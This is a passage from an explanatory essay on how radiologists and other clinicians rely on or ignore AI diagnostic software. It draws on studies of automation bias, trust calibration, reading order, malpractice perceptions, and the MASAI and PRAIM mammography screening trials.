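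Both habits are reasonable up to a point, because most warnings from the invented tool described earlier were false, while 99.4% of the scans without a warning were free of disease. Readers go wrong when they apply that 99.4% to a scan on which they have already seen something suspicious. The figure covers all scans without a warning, most of which would look normal to anyone, and disease is more common among the suspicious ones. A missing mark is also weaker evidence against the cancers a reader is most likely to be unsure about, because cancers that are hard for people tend to be hard for software too. In Povyakalo and colleagues' data, CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

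A wrong mark is easier to deal with than a missing one because the reader can check the marked spot, recognise normal tissue and move on. Finding something the AI failed to mark means searching the whole image again. Checking marks still takes time, though. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although the cases with more marks may also have been harder.

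This explains why readers might ignore false marks, but not why they did better with them than without them. The scores may have reassured them. On the normal mammogram with three marks, the software scored two regions at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. A reader worried about one of those regions may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that it was probably harmless. The improvement also started from a very low level. Even with AI, the median reader recalled about six in ten of these healthy women.

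Less experienced readers follow false AI marks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the spot in question was normal. With the false mark, they were certain in only seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 ratings both with and without the mark.

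The readers' comments suggest that people may act on a mark without trusting it. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very few aneurysms, so they worried little about any it might have overlooked.

Trust can also raise a radiologist's confidence without changing the decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists revised their mammogram assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI.

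### What the order of rounds and the choice of cases leave uncertain

All ten Nottingham readers did the unaided round first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the results. In the first round, they recalled most of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. In the second, they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which would also have happened if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The eye-tracking data count against this explanation, since a general change in caution should not have affected only the cases the AI got wrong, but the changes in gaze were small. The Munich study handled order effects better by having each reader do half the cases with AI and half without in each session, then swap.

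The mix of cases was also far from normal, since two thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, assumes a rate of about 0.4% for screening in North America and points out that people miss a larger share of cases as disease becomes rarer.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much the share of cancers among mammograms may change how radiologists read them. The study used mammograms from 758 women in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists who originally read them during ordinary screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%, while those who read them for the study, without AI, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually realised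 how common cancer was and began to recall more women. These readers were not the original radiologists and did not have the women's earlier images, so the share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

The Stockholm readers then reread the mammograms with Lunit's software. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the software, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it. They changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of those 168, 111 were of healthy women and 57 of women with cancer.

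This result is broadly consistent with Nottingham's and comes from many more cases. But the study has the same fixed order and six-week gap, and two of its three readers also co-wrote the paper. It also shows that following the AI can have benefits as well as harms. The software had been set to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, and it moved the readers back towards that level. In a real screening programme, where almost everyone is healthy, following the AI in this way would spare many more women an unnecessary recall for each cancer missed as a result.

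### How much help would make up for the harm

Readers who lose some cancers by following the AI may gain others because of its correct marks. Suppose that the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham. Let *g* be the rise in their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI does mark. Across all cancers, they lose 0.32*m* and gain (1 − *m*)*g*. The two are equal when

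*g* = 0.32*m* / (1 − *m*).

The table applies this to 1,000 cancers.

| Share the AI misses | Cancers it misses | Cancers readers lose | Gain needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 32 | 32 of 900, or 3.6 points |
| 20% | 200 | 64 | 64 of 800, or 8 points |
| 31% | 310 | 99 | 99 of 690, or 14.4 points |

The last row uses the miss rate of Lunit's software alone in the Stockholm set (118 of 379 cancers). The gain needed rises faster than the miss rate because a higher miss rate means more losses to offset and fewer marked cancers in which to offset them.

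How much readers can gain is also limited by how many cancers they find unaided. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, unaided readers recognised 90% of the cancers that the tool marked correctly. Such readers could improve by ten percentage points at most, so they could break even in the first two rows but not in the third. Weaker readers have more room to improve. Pesapane notes that a week after the Nottingham study appeared, *Radiology* published another study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible if the general radiologists had been missing many cancers that the AI marked.

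The calculation illustrates the trade-off but does not estimate AI's effect on patients. The 32 points come from ten readers and 14 selected cancers, and the loss might be smaller or larger in daily work. The calculation also leaves out healthy women, for whom AI may prevent or cause a recall. Screening trials measure the net effect directly.

### When errors are rare and the tool is familiar

In the Nottingham set, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. A tool in normal use is wrong much less often, so it should cause less total harm. The lower error rate does not show whether readers are also less likely to follow each error.

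Some useful figures come from pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion 12 times. Over the whole trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with AI and 32 got worse.

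The AI misled the pathologists in only 12 of more than 5,000 diagnoses, but in most of those diagnoses it could not have misled them. Its suggestion was wrong in 120 cases, and in 81 of these the pathologists had already been wrong without AI and ended up agreeing with it. They therefore had a correct diagnosis to give up in at most 39 cases, and they gave it up in 12, or at least 31%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI's errors did little harm mainly because they were rare, not because the pathologists were good at spotting them.

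*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a less favourable balance. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the study tested whether AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Wrong advice therefore overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. This happened equally often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates then appeared to be further from the truth.

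Better software may make people more likely to follow its errors. In a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, some readers used a highly accurate AI and others a less accurate one. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, readers changed their judgments more often with the accurate AI (67% against 59%) and also performed better. The researchers told RSNA that people are more susceptible to AI that performs well. Following an accurate tool more often is sensible on average, but it leaves readers less prepared for the cases it gets wrong.

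Familiarity with AI does not clearly protect readers either. In the chest X-ray study, readers' previous experience with AI made no significant difference to their performance with it. The readers in Alberdi's experiment had all used the same CAD tool in the earlier trial, which may have contributed to the problem because they had learned to expect few misses. The Nottingham readers had little experience with AI, so their results don't show how people behave after years of using the same product.

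People are sceptical of AI in some settings. European screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared what second readers did when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Overall, final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy's team summarises, wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more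 general tendency to follow advice.

Readers' knowledge of a tool can also go out of date. In an editorial on the Nottingham study that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists used to good performance may not notice a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

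## When the AI is right and the clinician ignores it

A radiologist who has been misled by software may come to distrust it too much. Suppose the software correctly marks the nodule at the bottom of the gallbladder patient's lungs, but she dismisses the mark because the last ten she checked were blood vessels. The patient then goes home without a follow-up scan. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for a habit of ignoring AI output because of mistrust, inconsistency or earlier bad experience.

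### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on when people use automation builds on *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes whether a person intends to rely on it, but reliance is a behaviour and doesn't always follow from intention. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. A surgeon could trust an anatomy overlay and still work without it because a vessel is bleeding and she does not want to wait for someone to turn it on.

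People can also rely on advice they think poorly of. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 emergency and internal medicine doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis labelled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all the suggestions. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice lower, but the label did not significantly change their accuracy. A hospital that knew only these ratings might have expected the radiologists to resist the AI's mistakes.

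Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting automation that could help. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust also needs resolution, meaning that large differences in the machine's capability produce large differences in trust. Suppose nodule software is right on 90% of scans overall, but on only 60% of those blurred by the patient's breathing. A radiologist who trusts it equally on every scan may trust it the right amount on average but far too much on the blurred ones.

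### Following more or following better

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. The table shows invented results for a radiologist who rejects some of its answers.

| | Radiologist gives the AI's answer | Radiologist gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 scans) | 850 correct | 50 wrong (disuse) |
| AI wrong (100 scans) | 30 wrong (misuse) | 70 correct |

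She gets 920 scans right, compared with the AI's 900, and agrees with the AI on 880. A colleague who also agrees with the AI on 880 scans, but chooses at random which 120 of its answers to reject, would on average reject 108 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and so get 804 scans right.

The colleague would do better if he followed the AI more often, but following it every time would only get him to 900 correct answers. To beat the AI, he has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Since the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, he must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and this gets harder as the software improves.

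The 850 scans in the first cell include some for which the radiologist would have given the same answer without the AI, so a high rate of agreement does not show that she relies on the AI.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement. The economists recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past Stanford patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

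The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each possible finding was. Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, they took them into account, and their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's. But their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the panel's verdict. These results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

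The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure without the AI. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how well the radiologists could have done. In two of the experiment's three versions, the same radiologist judged the same X-ray with and without AI. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from both the radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. They compared this ideal combination with the estimate the radiologist gave with AI. In a simpler calculation, combining the two sources well would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

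### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The radiologist multiplies her odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is when the finding is present than when it is absent.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source, where 1 means using it fully. The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26. At 0.26, evidence from the AI that should triple the odds raises them by only a third.

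The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. But the prediction was based on the same X-ray they had examined, so it partly repeated information they had already used.

Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 25%. For an average patient, a prediction of 25% is a warning, because it triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. But suppose that, with shadows like this one, the AI gives a prediction of 25% twice as often when the finding is absent as when it is present. The radiologist should then treat the prediction as reassuring and halve her odds.

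| How she uses the AI's prediction | She multiplies her odds by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 50% |
| Combines it correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| Allows for the overlap, but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 3 | 75% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 1.33 | 57% |

The last row corresponds to the behaviour that Agarwal and colleagues inferred from their data. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, whereas ideally combining the prediction with their own assessment would have lowered them.

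Underweighting the AI does not explain this by itself, because a radiologist who allows for the overlap but underweights the prediction still moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. In the example, persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more without teaching her about the overlap would make her estimate worse, moving it from 57% towards 75%.

The weights come from a model of how people update their beliefs, and the researchers had not preregistered that part of the analysis. The model also assumes that the radiologists' unaided estimates capture the information they share with the AI. The finding that average accuracy did not improve does not depend on these assumptions.

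Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, because radiologists were poor at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if they used its predictions correctly. The calculation covers one finding at a time and does not account for how radiologists might change their behaviour once they knew which cases they were being given.

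### Who benefits?

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with AI. In an earlier analysis of 140 of them, the effect varied widely. One radiologist who judged whether X-rays were abnormal at all gave estimates almost 9 points further from the panel's on a 100-point scale with AI, while another's were more than 5 points closer. Some of this variation is chance. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit.

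Martin (2026) returned to the question in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using data from all 227 radiologists. Martin explains that a radiologist who happens to do badly on a case without AI looks less skilled and also appears to gain more from AI, even if the AI had no effect. To avoid this bias, Martin measured each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of patients and used different patients for the unaided results in the comparison.

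Across 15 types of finding, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy tended to gain more after Martin controlled for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to accept advice. But the association was small, about half a percentage point per standard deviation, and it was not statistically significant with another measure of calibration.

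Gaube and colleagues also reported individual differences, but these are weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently more susceptible to wrong advice than others. About 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, while another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received it. But each radiologist received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being misled each time, a quarter would be misled twice and a quarter not at all, which is close to the reported results.

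### Five years in one hospital system

Hospital records provide stronger evidence of lasting differences. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan up the worklist and displayed an orange alert with a heat map on the relevant slice.

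Even after five years of AI use, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. How often they agreed with the software was not clearly related to their experience. Radiologists who hovered their mouse over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive results. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered over alerts and among those who hovered over nearly half of them. The researchers suggest that those who rarely hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered over nearly half the alerts were checking it. If so, the same agreement rate can result from different behaviour.

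Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less willing to question it. Comparing the AI's output with the radiologists' reports cannot settle this, because it does not show who was right. Repeat scans help little, since only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot may have dissolved by then.

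Even the 30% rejection rate is not necessarily evidence of disuse. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the sensitivity of such software at 88% and its specificity at 86%. If 10% of patients had a clot, software with that accuracy would produce 88 correct warnings and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans, so radiologists would be right to reject more than half of the warnings. The hospital's software may have been considerably more accurate, but judging the rejection rate requires knowing its accuracy.

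### Why other experiments found too much following

These results seem to conflict with the Cologne and Nottingham experiments, in which AI errors misled even experienced mammogram readers. This is partly because the mammography experiments measured how much worse readers did when the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still follow some of its errors, because even a small weight can change a close decision.

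The information participants received about the AI's accuracy does not seem to explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists performance figures and 50 example cases. Only 16% thought afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, but the radiologists still underweighted it.

How the AI's output is displayed may matter more. A radiologist can adjust her estimate slightly after seeing a probability, but a suggested BI-RADS category encourages her to accept or reject it outright. Agarwal and colleagues' AI also didn't mark where findings were, so radiologists had no marked location to check. But these experiments differed in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of the display.

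Whether radiologists benefit from AI probably also depends on the task and the tool. Those in the chest X-ray experiment did not benefit on average, but Kocak describes a study of prostate MRI in which AI assistance helped. In that study, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations. With AI, their sensitivity for significant cancers rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

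Higher stakes could make clinicians more or less willing to follow AI. Agarwal and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy, which made no significant difference, but a bonus is a poor substitute for the risk of a lawsuit. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that clinicians held responsible for AI errors will follow the AI only when it agrees with their own judgement and standard practice. In the Munich aneurysm study, by contrast, two readers said legal concerns would make them follow up marks they doubted. The effect of liability may depend on whether following the AI or overriding it would be harder to defend.

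Experience with a particular product is another possible explanation, since radiologists in the lung-clot study rejected fewer warnings after the first year. A hospital might therefore see too much scepticism when it introduces a tool and too little a year later. But experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the Nottingham readers had little experience with AI and still followed its errors.

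All these results come from doctors reading medical images, not from surgeons during operations. The problem of overlapping information could still arise in surgery, because a surgeon and an anatomy overlay rely on the same camera. If scar tissue makes the common bile duct look like the cystic duct to her, the software may make the same mistake. She should therefore be less reassured when the overlay matches her judgment than when a separate test does, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts with contrast dye.

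## When the AI's result appears: reading order, triage and draft reports

A radiologist can weigh an AI's opinion against her own only if she has formed one. That depends partly on when the software shows its result. In concurrent reading, she sees it while first reading the images. In second-reader use, she reads the images unaided first and sees it afterwards. Triage software acts earlier, deciding which scans people read first or how many people read each one. In some proposals, the AI clears normal scans without a human reader. Drafting software writes a report for the radiologist to edit.

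| Position in the workflow | What the radiologist knows before seeing the AI's output | Error that becomes harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | The patient's history, but nothing from the images | A finding the AI left unmarked |
| Second-reader use | Her own complete reading | Her own mistake, if she defends it against a correct mark |
| Urgency ranking | Nothing from the images, and the scan's place in the queue hints at the AI's result | An emergency the AI missed, which now waits longer |
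| AI sets the number of readers | Often nothing but the risk score | A cancer with a low score, because no second person looks |
| AI clears scans alone | She never opens the scan | Every disease the AI misses |
| AI drafts the report | Often nothing from the images | A finding the draft leaves out |

### Deciding before looking at the AI

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one encounters. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment on estimating tumour cells, measured how far experts moved from their unaided estimate towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average was 0.51, so an expert who had said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would typically end up near 30%. Experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure.

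Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate makes sense when the expert and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because the average of the two is then the best estimate available. But it does harm when experts move just as far toward bad advice.

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other kinds of cognitive forcing, which are design features that interrupt quick judgement. They showed 199 people, recruited online, photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some participants immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with explanations. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

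Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestions immediately, though they still followed some. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, so if a hospital lets radiologists choose their own settings, many might turn the protection off.

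In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to clinical radiology than choosing ingredients. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results together with each X-ray. The other group entered provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the results.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers, rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its result immediately benefited from following it, but only slightly because they also followed its errors. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

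Radiologists can evidently anchor on their own provisional answers as well as on the AI's. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's result made these radiologists harder to mislead but also harder to correct, so whether it helps depends on how often the AI is right when they are wrong. The sample was small, and Fogliato and colleagues deliberately favoured X-rays on which experts disagreed.

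Answering first took no more time overall, which surprised the researchers. This may be because the radiologists seldom reopened a case. If so, the procedure added no time partly because they made little use of the AI. AI support does not necessarily save time either. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a mammography experiment in which reading took about the same time with AI (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds), while sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%.

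### What jurors make of the reading order

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also protect the radiologist in court. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people judged an invented malpractice case. In the case, a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and had a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and was left with irreversible brain damage.

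*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compared two versions of a case in which a radiologist used AI. In one, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it unaided and then again with the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The study's abstract reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, against 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had read it twice. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the second figure is close to the one for a radiologist who had no AI.

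This gives radiologists a reason to record an unaided reading first, even if they then barely consider the AI's result. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, expects two readings to take longer and says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh the extra time against the legal benefit. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, his team also argues that reading twice should reduce anchoring and so presumably improve accuracy. The veterinary experiment supports the claim about anchoring but not the expected gain in accuracy.

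Radiologists also have a legal incentive to agree with the AI. In the team's earlier experiments with the same case, mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when the AI reached the same wrong conclusion. Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that disagreeing has become too costly for radiologists, and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. The jurors' leniency could also weaken the incentive to keep searching a scan that the AI has not flagged.

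The participants read a short description online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The AI was also right in both versions, so the study cannot show whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the disease.

### Someone else moves back in the queue

Ranking scans by urgency doesn't change the total amount of reading, so every scan that moves forward delays the ones it passes. Suppose the gallbladder patient's scan is tenth in the queue and each scan takes six minutes to read. He would wait 54 minutes. If the software moves four scans from behind his to the front, he would wait 78 minutes.

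An extra 24 minutes probably matters little for an inflamed gallbladder, but it could matter a great deal for a brain bleed that the software missed. False alarms make these delays worse, and with the hypothetical tool described earlier, about two in three of the scans moved up the queue would have been moved unnecessarily.

The order may also influence the reading itself. A radiologist who knows how the queue works can infer that the scans at the bottom are probably harmless, which may be falsely reassuring. A hospital can limit the delay by capping how long any unflagged scan may wait, but the cap doesn't address this false reassurance.

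### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Where two people read each mammogram, triage can save work by reserving the second reader for riskier scans. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

In the screening procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score from the start, on the worklist and beside the images. Marks on suspicious areas were available only for scores of 8 to 10, and readers looked at the images without them first. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was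 an obvious false alarm.

The figures below for readings and cancers found at screening are from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other outcomes are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

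| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial did not time the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated that among the first 80,000 women alone, the reduction saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

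The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded by a small margin.

The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so sensitivity was about 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

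Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises sensitivity. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

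### Why the trial and the laboratory can both be right

Experiments on automation bias found that readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. MASAI does not contradict this, because it measured the net result over all women, not what readers did when the software was wrong. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers in the Nottingham experiment, whereas in MASAI's interim results, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had the top score, so the software was usually right about them.

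That count leaves out the cancers nobody found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version of Transpara on past mammograms and found that only 45% of interval cancers received a score of 10, so more than half would have gone to a single reader with a reassuring score. A newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers scored 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but did not raise the share of interval cancers.

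MASAI was also designed to use the score's influence on radiologists. Lång's team expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to dismiss fewer cancers when it was high. This works if the score is informative. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations, or about one in 5,000, so being more suspicious of these examinations would have led to many false alarms for each extra cancer found.

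Lång's team took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. But that rate can reflect only one form of the bias, recalling healthy women because of a wrong mark. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer because of a low score, it may turn up later as an interval cancer. The total number of interval cancers in the final results is reassuring, but the results cannot show how many of the 82 a radiologist would have caught without seeing the score.

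In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, so the women without AI did not get two independent opinions either. The trial introduced AI support and changed the number of readers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. It therefore provides little evidence about adding AI to a single radiologist's work. It involved one reading centre, one product and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Lång's team warned that over-reliance could grow once people believe the system is safe.

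### Germany's safety net

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each radiologist chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI.

The software, made by a company called Vara, showed its results at two points. It tagged 57% of scans as normal on the worklist, before anyone opened them. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed a warning only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. This warning, which Vara called a safety net, marked the location and prompted her to reconsider.

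Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because the warnings were rare and pointed to a specific place. Only follow-up can show how many of the rejected warnings also pointed to cancers.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

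PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists' choice of software seriously skewed the comparison. Some used the AI viewer for scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for much of the study and annotations were easier to share when everyone used the same software. This put a larger share of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and give more weight to scans that could plausibly have landed in either group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference depends on that correction. Several checks supported the correction, but MASAI avoided the problem through random assignment.

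Seeing a "normal" tag in advance may change how radiologists read a scan. With the AI viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net warning. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where the software computed the tags but radiologists did not use the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. Less attentive reading could explain the gap, but the counts are small and unadjusted, and radiologists using AI recalled slightly more women from these scans (1.2% against 1.1%).

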